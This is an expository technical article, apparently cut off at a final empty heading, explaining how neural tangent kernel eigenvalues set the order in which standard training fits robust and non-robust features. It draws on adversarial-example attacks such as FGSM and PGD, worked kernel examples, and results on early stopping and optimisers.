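# Why image classifiers lose adversarial robustness as they gain accuracy: the order in which training fits features

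## Adversarial examples, features and kernels

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "car" or "airplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Standard training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a collection of labelled, unaltered pictures. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures the network labels correctly, rises during training. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after someone slightly alters each picture to try to cause a mistake, and it can fall towards zero as clean accuracy rises. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) tracked wide two-layer networks as they learned to tell cars from airplanes, and robust accuracy ended at 0%.

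Tsilivis and Kempe proposed that robustness falls because of the order in which training fits features. In their account, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, first fits the patterns that belong to the largest eigenvalues of the network's kernel, a similarity measure. Features built on these patterns tend to still predict the label when an attacker changes the input slightly. Training later fits features that also predict the label but fail under attack, so accuracy keeps rising while robustness falls.

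Robustness also declines during training in related settings. In experiments on graph data, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that clean accuracy rises to a plateau, while longer training leaves the model more vulnerable to attack. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the first layers of image networks are most robust to noise and blur early in training and then become less so. Noise and blur aren't designed to fool the network, so this result is similar to the loss of adversarial robustness but doesn't confirm it.

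### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier that labeled the original correctly now mislabels it. Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its label and $\delta$ is the change. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ2 size of a change is its length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel value.

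Figures under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 measures are not interchangeable. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every number by up to that amount, so the total change can have an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.7. A common ℓ2 budget for the same pictures is 0.5.

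*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple reason why such small changes matter. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, an attacker can shift every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even when each pixel changes very little.

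The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs an image $x$ in a single step, moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss $L$, the penalty for a wrong answer. The result is $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings any pixel that has moved too far back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value.

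Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack at a particular budget, and a weak attack overstates it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

That network was a product of adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the training pictures afresh at each step and fits the network to the attacked versions:

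$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, while the same design reached 95.2% under standard training. There is a large debate on whether robustness must cost accuracy in this way, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) belongs to it. That debate compares finished networks that people trained differently. The puzzle about the course of training concerns a single network, trained in the standard way, at different moments.

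### Useful features and robust features

The proposed explanation depends on a distinction between kinds of feature. A feature, in the sense Tsilivis and Kempe use, is any function $\phi$ from inputs to a score whose sign can serve as a guess at the label, with $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x)=y\}\big]=\rho,$$

so that $\rho$ is simply its accuracy as a classifier. It counts as useful, without further qualification, when $\rho$ beats the policy of always guessing the commoner label. It is $\gamma$-robust if

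$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]=\gamma,$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of changes within the budget. The infimum picks the worst change for each input, so $\gamma$ is the feature's robust accuracy. A useful feature with $\gamma$ at or very near zero is a non-robust feature.

Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as robust if its robust accuracy is clearly above zero. This is a weak criterion, because a feature with $\gamma = 0.1$ on a balanced two-class problem would meet it, although a constant guess scores 0.5 under every attack.

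They adapted these definitions from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which used correlation with the label instead of accuracy. Two experiments in that paper are the main reason to believe that non-robust features exist in ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on pictures whose labels look wrong to a person. To make these pictures, they took a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and chose a target class for each training picture. They ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until the classifier assigned the picture to the target class, then relabelled the picture as that class. A person would see, for example, a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". They tested the new network on the unaltered test set with its true labels. With randomly chosen targets, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for normal training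 and 10% for guessing.

The attack may also have planted a faint trace of the target class's robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge some leakage of this sort. Their second version of the experiment addresses this concern better. It assigns each class a fixed different class as its target, so the robust features that remain in each picture consistently indicate the wrong answer. Relying on them would lower a network's accuracy on the test set, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

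Conversely, the other experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a replacement for each training picture. They started with an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the original, then gave it the original's label. The third row below shows the result of standard training, without attacks, on these "robustified" pictures. The last row shows a control, for which they built the replacements with a standard network instead.

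| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control rules out the possibility that any such reconstruction of the images would have helped. Still, the gap between the second and third rows is large, so filtering the data recovers only part of what adversarial training achieves.

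These experimental findings have held up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups set out to criticise them in the journal *Distill* but ended up replicating and extending them. The interpretation is less settled. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust features are truly useful, and proposes judging usefulness across several ways of learning. Ilyas and colleagues also grant that some adversarial examples may have other causes. Both experiments look only at finished networks, so they support the claim that standard training ends up using fragile features but don't show when it starts to use them.

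### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe used kernels to discuss when training fits each feature. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are. The Gram matrix contains the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, measures similarity by the effect of training. Suppose a network with output $f$ takes one small training step on the input $x'$. The step moves each weight in proportion to the gradient of $f(x')$ with respect to that weight. The output on some other input $x$ then changes in proportion to

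$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x').$$

Two inputs are similar, in this sense, when training on one moves the output on the other.

A case with four data points shows what this looks like. Let each "picture" have two pixels, and let the training set be A = (0.97, 0.26), B = (0.97, −0.26), C = (−0.97, 0.26) and D = (−0.97, −0.26). All four have length 1. A and B sit close together on the right, C and D close together on the left. The network has one wide hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive, and only the weights into that layer change. For this network the NTK has a closed form, which Tsilivis and Kempe used in their own experiments: the share of hidden units active on both inputs, multiplied by the inner product $x\cdot x'$. With random initial weights the share is $\tfrac12$ minus the angle between the inputs divided by 360°. A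 and B are 30° apart, so their entry is 0.417 × 0.866 = 0.36. The whole Gram matrix is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.07 |
| **C** | −0.07 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| **D** | 0 | −0.07 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A training step that raises the output on A by 0.50 also raises it on B by 0.36, lowers it slightly on C and does not change it on D.

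An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of values over the four points that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 0.93, is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates right from left. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0.79, and (1, −1, −1, 1), which pairs opposite corners, has 0.21. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1), which separates upper points from lower ones, has the smallest eigenvalue, 0.07.

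Labels are usually a mixture of such patterns. If D alone is labeled −1 and the rest +1, the four eigenvectors contribute equally to the label pattern, so they have the same label alignment. But gradient descent fits them at different speeds because it removes the error along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue. It fits the right–left part about fourteen times as fast as the upper–lower part.

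The kernel also extends each pattern from the four points to every input, which turns an eigenvector into a feature. In this example, the right–left feature is proportional to the first pixel and the upper–lower feature to the second. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 can flip the sign of the upper–lower feature at all four points and the sign of the right–left feature at none. So the feature that training fits quickly is the robust one, as the explanation requires. But the arrangement of the points guarantees this, since they lie far apart in one direction and close together in the other. Measurements are needed to determine whether photographs are arranged similarly.

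The NTK's Gram matrix generally changes during training because the gradients depend on the weights, although it was treated as fixed above. Jacot and colleagues proved that this change vanishes in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, given suitably scaled random initial weights and steps so small that training becomes a continuous flow. Their proof covers fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, though they thought the smoothness was a convenience rather than a requirement. Training in which the NTK stays fixed is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. With a squared-error loss, it reduces to a linear differential equation with an exact solution.

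Finite networks can come close to the kernel regime. Tsilivis and Kempe trained networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units at a small learning rate, and computed attacks from the kernel alone, without using the trained weights. At every stage of training, these attacks reduced accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the networks' own gradients. The kernel is therefore a fair approximation for studying robustness in networks of this kind. Networks with ordinary widths and learning rates often leave the kernel regime, so the argument needs separate support for them.

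### The links of the argument

With these terms the explanation comes apart into four claims.

1. **Order of fitting.** Gradient descent fits the top eigenvectors of the Gram matrix first.
2. **Low frequency.** The top eigenvectors correspond to functions whose output varies slowly as the input moves through input space.
3. **Robustness.** Features from the top eigenvectors tend to survive small attacks, while many features from further down are useful but non-robust.
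4. **The curve over training.** Robust accuracy therefore falls during the later part of standard training, while clean accuracy still rises.

The claims are not equally well supported. The first is a theorem in the kernel regime. The third rests on Tsilivis and Kempe's direct measurements of features from several kernels. The second is looser, since they write only that they "would associate" robust features with low-frequency functions. If the measurements are sound, the argument holds without the second claim, which serves to explain the measurements and connect them with the known tendency of networks to fit simple functions early. The four-point example shows that this connection is not automatic. Both of its extreme features are linear functions, and their eigenvalues differ because of the spread of the data.

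The fourth claim does not follow from the other three alone. A network keeps the robust features it fitted early when it adds fragile ones, so its robust accuracy could level off instead of falling. It falls only if the late features make the sign of the combined output easier to change. This can happen in the four-point example. If the output consists of the right–left feature alone, an attacker must move A a distance of 0.97 to change the output's sign. Once the upper–lower feature contributes equally to the output at A, a distance of 0.50 is enough, because that feature has to rise steeply to separate points that are so close together. How much this happens in a real network depends on how much of the label pattern lies along the late eigenvectors.

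Fitting noise could also explain why robust accuracy falls late in training. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) studies regression with noisy targets in the kernel regime. It proves that a network stopped early can reach the best possible rate for error under attack, and that one trained until it fits the data exactly is vulnerable. Part of what such a network fits late is noise, which has no predictive value. A fall in robust accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier is learning useful but fragile features, but the simultaneous rise in clean accuracy suggests that it is.

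## Why gradient descent fits the top eigenvectors first

The first of the four claims follows from a short calculation if the kernel stays fixed during training and the loss is the squared error, $\tfrac12\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)^2$. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels, $f_t(X)$ the network's outputs on $X$ at time $t$, and $\Theta$ the Gram matrix. The residual $r_t=f_t(X)-Y$ is the remaining error.

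### The error along each eigenvector

With learning rate $\eta$, a small training step on the input $x_j$ changes the output on $x_k$ by $-\eta\,\Theta(x_k,x_j)$ times the residual at $x_j$. Adding up the effects of all the training inputs, and letting the steps become very small, gives

$$\frac{dr_t}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\, r_t .$$

This equation ties together the errors on all the pictures. The eigenvectors separate it into independent parts. Since $\Theta$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length 1, with $\Theta v_i=\lambda_i v_i$, and any residual is a sum of multiples of them. Let $c_i(t)=v_i^\top r_t$ be the amount of error along $v_i$. Multiplying the equation by $v_i^\top$ leaves

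$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-\eta\lambda_i c_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i(t)=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,c_i(0).$$

Each component of the error therefore decays independently of the others, at the rate that the four-point example took for granted.

If $\eta=1$, training has fitted 90% of a component when $e^{-\lambda_i t}=0.1$, which happens at $t\approx 2.3/\lambda_i$. Components with eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 therefore reach 90% after about 2.3, 23 and 230 units of time.

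| Eigenvalue | Share fitted at t = 2.3 | at t = 23 | at t = 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |

Gradient descent therefore fits the top eigenvectors first in the sense that it fits them fastest. It starts fitting all the components at once, and the slow ones are already growing while the fast ones finish.

With a finite step size, each step multiplies the error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$. If $\eta\lambda_1$ is at most 1, the order is the same as before. If it is larger, the step overshoots along $v_1$. At $\eta\lambda_1=1.9$, the top component changes sign at every step and keeps 90% of its size, so it shrinks more slowly than a component with $\eta\lambda_i=0.5$, which loses half. The ordering therefore depends on a small learning rate as well as a fixed kernel.

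Jacot and colleagues computed the first three eigenvalues for 512 handwritten MNIST digits: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At $\eta=1$ the 90% times would be about 50, 2,100 and 3,000. They then trained networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. In theory the error should decay exponentially along that eigenvector, and the output should not move in any other direction. The wider networks matched this more closely. The narrow ones converged faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

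### The prediction as a sum of features

The same residuals drive the output on an input $x$ that is not in the training set. Let $\Theta(x,X)$ be the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. If the network's output is zero at the start, adding up the changes until time $t$ gives the formula that Tsilivis and Kempe use:

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)Y .$$

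Writing $\Theta$ in terms of its eigenvectors turns this into a weighted sum:

$$f_t(x)=\sum_i\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\big)\,f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^\top Y .$$

The number $v_i^\top Y$ measures how much of the label pattern lies along $v_i$. The product $\Theta(x,X)v_i$ extends the pattern $v_i$ to the new input, as in the four-point example. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ scales the result so that $f^{(i)}$ equals $v_i$ multiplied by $v_i^\top Y$ on the training pictures.

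These $f^{(i)}$ are the features whose usefulness and robustness Tsilivis and Kempe measured. None of them depends on $t$, so training in the kernel regime leaves the features unchanged and only raises each one's weight from 0 towards 1. A feature's usefulness and robustness depend only on its sign, so they stay constant, and any change in the network's robustness has to come from the changing weights.

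A real network does not start with an output of zero. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, give the extra term this creates:

$$f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)f_0(X).$$

During training, the network's initial output $f_0$ fades on the training inputs, again fastest along the top eigenvectors, but some of it generally remains on other inputs. Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract $f_0$ from the network's output before comparing it with the kernel.

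### How fast and how much

The eigenvalue sets how fast training fits a component, and label alignment measures the size of that component in the labels. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines the alignment of $v_i$ as $(v_i^\top Y)^2/\|Y\|^2$, the share of the labels' squared norm that lies along $v_i$, so the alignments of all the eigenvectors sum to 1.

Two artificial data sets from *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) show why rate and size need separate treatment. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the kernel is the inner product. In the first set, the two classes centre on +1 and −1 along the first axis, with variance 0.5 on that axis and 3 on the second. In the second set, the centres are +0.1 and −0.1, and the variances are 0.01 and 10. Only the first axis separates the classes. With large samples, its eigenvector holds two-thirds of the label pattern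 in the first set and half in the second, so the amounts to fit are similar, but the rates are not. The eigenvalue of the useful axis is half that of the useless one in the first set and one five-hundredth of it in the second.

A common summary measure, $Y^\top\Theta Y/(\|Y\|^2\|\Theta\|_F)$, combines the eigenvalues with the label alignment of their eigenvectors. Here $\|\Theta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure is about 0.30 for the first set and 0.001 for the other, and nearly all of that difference is due to the eigenvalues. In both sets, the top eigenvector has almost no label alignment, so fast learning along it does little to fit the labels. Similarly, the first eigenvector for the MNIST digits is almost constant, so it cannot separate classes.

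Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that rate and size together determine the whole training curve. Their network is the one in the four-point example. If the initial weights are small enough, then after $k$ steps

$$\|Y-f_k(X)\|^2\approx\sum_i(1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i^\top Y)^2 .$$

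The theorem requires a width that grows at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples, far beyond any real network, but its qualitative prediction works well for networks of ordinary size. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lie mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, as the formula predicts, and was extremely slow on labels they constructed to lie along the bottom eigenvector.

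They also bounded the error on new inputs. For $n$ training examples, the main term of the bound is $\sqrt{2\,Y^\top\Theta^{-1}Y/n}$. Since $Y^\top\Theta^{-1}Y=\sum_i (v_i^\top Y)^2/\lambda_i$, any part of the label pattern that lies along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue contributes heavily to the bound. As they mixed in more random labels, this term and the measured error rose roughly together.

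*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (Marreddy and Liu, 2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, the squared projection of the labels onto an eigenvector, $(v_i^\top Y)^2$, is roughly proportional to the squared eigenvalue, $\lambda_i^2$, except for the top few eigenvectors. This pattern appeared in both a convolutional and a fully connected network and persisted through training. Outside those top few, an eigenvector with a tenth of another's eigenvalue therefore takes ten times as long to fit and holds about a hundredth as much of the squared label pattern.

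Marreddy and Liu trace the exponent to close pairs of inputs. Suppose two pictures are a small angle $\theta$ apart. The eigenvector that contrasts them has an eigenvalue of order $\theta$. If labels change only gradually as the input moves, the difference between the two labels is of order $\theta$, so its square is of order $\theta^2$, the same order as the squared eigenvalue. For class labels, this assumption means that the classes are separated by a margin, so pictures that are close enough always share a label.

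This matters for the fourth claim, that late features reduce robustness. Each late feature adds very little to the output on the training pictures, so it can reduce robustness only by being steep or by being one of very many. Marreddy and Liu averaged over batches of 100 pictures, and a matrix of that size lacks the thousands of tiny eigenvalues that a full training set produces, so their results are a less certain guide to the far end of the spectrum.

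They also found that the squared initial residual along $v_i$ falls only as $\lambda_i$, more slowly than the labels' squared component, which falls as $\lambda_i^2$. For small eigenvalues, the residual must therefore be mostly the network's random initial output. Late in training, such a network would then mostly be canceling that output and learning only a little about the labels.

### Early stopping as a spectral filter

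When training stops at time $t$, components with eigenvalues well above $1/(\eta t)$ are almost fully fitted, and those well below it have hardly begun to be fitted. Stopping early therefore acts as a spectral filter, a rule that weights each component according to its eigenvalue. Jacot and colleagues gave this as a reason to stop early, because the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

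Ridge regression reaches a similar filter without any notion of time. It fits the labels while penalising large solutions, with a constant $z$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, write its predictions on the training set as a sum over eigenvectors, in which each label component has weight $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+z)$. The same weights apply to the features $f^{(i)}$ on new inputs. Matching the two methods by $z=1/(\eta t)$ gives, for the example above at $t=23$:

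| Eigenvalue | Weight under early stopping | Weight under ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 21% | 19% |

The early-stopping weight is always the larger of the two, by at most about 30%. The gap is widest for eigenvalues a little above $z$. For very small eigenvalues, both weights are close to $\eta\lambda_i t$.

*The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020) traces the connection between early stopping and ridge regression back to 1974. For linear regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that the estimation error of gradient descent in continuous time is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at the matching penalty. With the best stopping time and the best penalty, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22.

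It is less clear whether early stopping or a ridge penalty works better. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds that early stopping matches the best ridge penalty only in degenerate cases, whereas *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) has the subtitle "Implicit Regularization Dominates Explicit Regularization". Using both at full strength adds little, since *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that early stopping no longer helps once the ridge penalty is strong enough.

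These comparisons measure error on unaltered inputs, as do the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Using synthetic targets, they found that a ridge penalty helped only when the target lay along the bottom eigenvectors, and then only slightly. A filter that barely changes clean accuracy could still change robust accuracy if it suppresses the fragile features. If Tsilivis and Kempe's explanation is right, a kernel classifier with a ridge penalty should be about as robust as a wide network stopped at the matching time, because the two weight the same features in nearly the same way. This prediction could be tested.

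### Cross-entropy, momentum and adaptive optimisers

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which compares the label with a predicted probability. The kernel still determines how the outputs change, but it now multiplies a different residual. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, write this residual as the difference between the label and the probability $1/(1+e^{-f})$. While the outputs are near zero, this probability is about $\tfrac12+f/4$, so the equation is linear again. Each component then follows the same law as before at a quarter of the rate, and gradient descent still fits the top eigenvectors first.

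Later in training, the components stop being independent. The probability formula acts on each picture separately, which mixes the eigenvectors, and pictures that the network already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing. If the network can separate the data, no finite outputs minimize the loss, so the outputs keep growing. Yu and colleagues prove that, at any finite width, the kernel eventually moves away from the fixed NTK if training continues indefinitely. The approximation can still hold when training time is fixed and width grows, and Lee and colleagues found good agreement between wide networks and their linear approximations across several loss functions. Under cross-entropy, the ordering is therefore a good guide to early training but not to the very long run.

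Momentum, which adds a running average of past steps to each new one, keeps the order but can narrow the gaps between fitting times. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) matches a continuous-time version at time $t=\sqrt{2/z}$ to ridge regression with penalty $z$. The matching penalty therefore falls as $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for plain gradient descent. By that scaling, a component with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue takes about ten times as long to fit, compared with a hundred times under plain gradient descent.

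Adaptive optimisers are a bigger problem for the argument, because they change the kernel. Adam, the most widely used, divides the step for each weight by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, model this as gradient descent with the kernel $J\Pi J^\top$ instead of the ordinary $JJ^\top$, where $J$ contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights and $\Pi$ is a diagonal matrix of Adam's scaling factors. Error then shrinks fastest along the top eigenvectors of the rescaled kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe measured features of the ordinary kernel, so their results may not apply to networks trained with Adam. Ainslie and colleagues studied networks that solve a differential equation, so their results don't establish how much the rescaling matters for image classifiers.

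There is some evidence that the choice of optimizer matters for classification. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate artificial clusters. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary.

Other optimisers can reverse the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) presents results by Vasudeva and colleagues on two-layer linear networks. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the components of the solution one at a time, from largest to smallest. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the optimiser Muon, learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the smallest first. These networks are outside the kernel regime and much simpler than an image classifier, but the result shows that fitting the large components first depends on the optimiser as well as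 on the network and the data.

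## Why the top eigenvectors are smooth, low-frequency functions

In the kernel regime, the order of fitting depends only on the eigenvalues, whatever the top eigenvectors look like. The second claim is that the top eigenvectors vary slowly across input space. This is a theorem when the inputs are spread evenly over a circle or a sphere. Photographs are spread far less evenly, and for them the claim rests on experiments and partial extensions of the theory.

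### Frequency on a circle and on a sphere

Function frequency is how fast a classifier's output varies as its input changes. The inputs in the four-point example lie on a circle, so a single angle $\theta$ describes each one. The functions $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ oscillate $k$ times in one turn, so their frequency is $k$. At frequency 1 the output changes sign every 180°, and at frequency 10 it changes sign every 18°. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call this response frequency to distinguish it from how fast brightness varies across the pixels of an image.

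Images with $d$ pixel values and length 1 lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where spherical harmonics take the place of sines and cosines. These harmonics are polynomials in the pixel values. Their degree $k$ serves as the frequency, because a harmonic of degree $k$ oscillates at most $k$ times along any great circle. Harmonics of degree 0 are constant, those of degree 1 are linear functions (weighted sums of the pixel values), and those of degree 2 include products such as $x_1x_2$.

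These waves are the eigenfunctions of the kernel, the limits that its eigenvectors approach as the training points fill the sphere evenly. The reason is symmetry. The random initial weights of a fully connected network favour no direction, so for inputs of length 1 its NTK depends only on the angle between them. On the circle, multiplying a pattern by the Gram matrix then amounts to an integral:

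$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(\theta-\varphi)\cos(k\varphi)\,d\varphi=\cos(k\theta)\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}K(u)\cos(ku)\,du .$$

The two sides are equal because $K(u)=K(-u)$, which makes the sine terms cancel. The kernel only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenfunction and the integral on the right is its eigenvalue. On a sphere, the Funk–Hecke theorem gives the same result, and all harmonics of a given degree have the same eigenvalue.

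The integral also suggests why the eigenvalue falls with frequency. The kernel is largest for nearby inputs and declines gradually with the angle, so the positive and negative parts of a wave that oscillates many times over that decline mostly cancel. The smoother the kernel, the more completely they cancel. The kernel of a ReLU network has a kink at $u=0$, and on the circle a kink leaves a remainder of order $1/k^2$. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise traces the bias of general deep networks to their smoothness.

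### How fast the eigenvalues fall

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, computed the eigenvalues exactly for the two-layer network of the four-point example. They found that the network cannot represent odd frequencies above 1 without biases, the constants that hidden units add to their weighted sums before applying the ReLU. This is because $\max(z,0)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$. Without a bias, the first term is linear in the input and has frequency 1. The second term has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it contains only even frequencies, since waves of odd frequency change sign between those points. Any sum of these units is therefore a linear function plus even frequencies.

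Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network to 51 points from $\cos3\theta$ by adjusting only the output weights. The network matched every point by combining even frequencies, but was badly wrong between them. Gradient descent on the first layer, the case the kernel describes, made no significant progress on odd frequencies even at the training points.

Biases break the symmetry and restore the missing frequencies. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalues for $k\ge1$ become

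$$\mu_1=\frac1{\pi^2}+\frac18,\qquad \mu_k=\frac{k^2+1}{\pi^2(k^2-1)^2}\ \ (k\text{ even}),\qquad \mu_k=\frac1{\pi^2k^2}\ \ (k\ge3\text{ odd}).$$

Fitting time is proportional to $1/\mu_k$, so at high frequencies it grows as $k^2$. If it grew that way at all frequencies, frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to fit as frequency 1. The exact formulas give the following times, each relative to frequency 1 in the same network.

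| Frequency | Square rule | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 | never |
| 4 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 217 | 120 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,000 | 1,110 |

With biases, the ratio between frequencies 1 and 10 is about twice what the square rule gives, because the linear half of the ReLU adds $\tfrac18$ to the eigenvalue for frequency 1, which makes that frequency exceptionally fast to learn. Between frequencies 3 and 30, the ratio is almost exactly 100.

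The missing odd frequencies probably matter little for photographs. If pixel values stay between 0 and 1, $x$ and $-x$ can't both be pictures, so a function that must have the same value at $x$ and $-x$ can still take any values on the pictures.

The eigenvalues fall faster in higher dimensions. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) proves that the eigenvalues of even-degree harmonics fall as $k^{-d}$ for large $k$, and that those of odd degrees above one are zero. Doubling a high frequency therefore multiplies the fitting time by four on the circle and by eight on an ordinary sphere. If only the last layer trains, the kernel is smoother and its eigenvalues fall as $k^{-d-2}$. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) gives this faster rate for a ReLU kernel with biases and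 proves that all its eigenvalues are positive. For networks with biases and any number of layers, *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that the eigenvalues fall no faster than $k^{-d}$.

These rates describe large $k$, which a training set of photographs is too small to reach. CIFAR-10 pictures have $d=3{,}072$, which gives one constant function, 3,072 independent linear ones and about 4.7 million of degree 2. There are only 50,000 training pictures, so the Gram matrix has at most 50,000 eigenvectors. If the pictures were spread evenly over the sphere, the theory would separate the constant and linear functions from the rest but predict little else. It would not rank the linear functions among themselves, since they would all share one eigenvalue. Any finer ordering has to come from the uneven distribution of real pictures.

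### Trained networks

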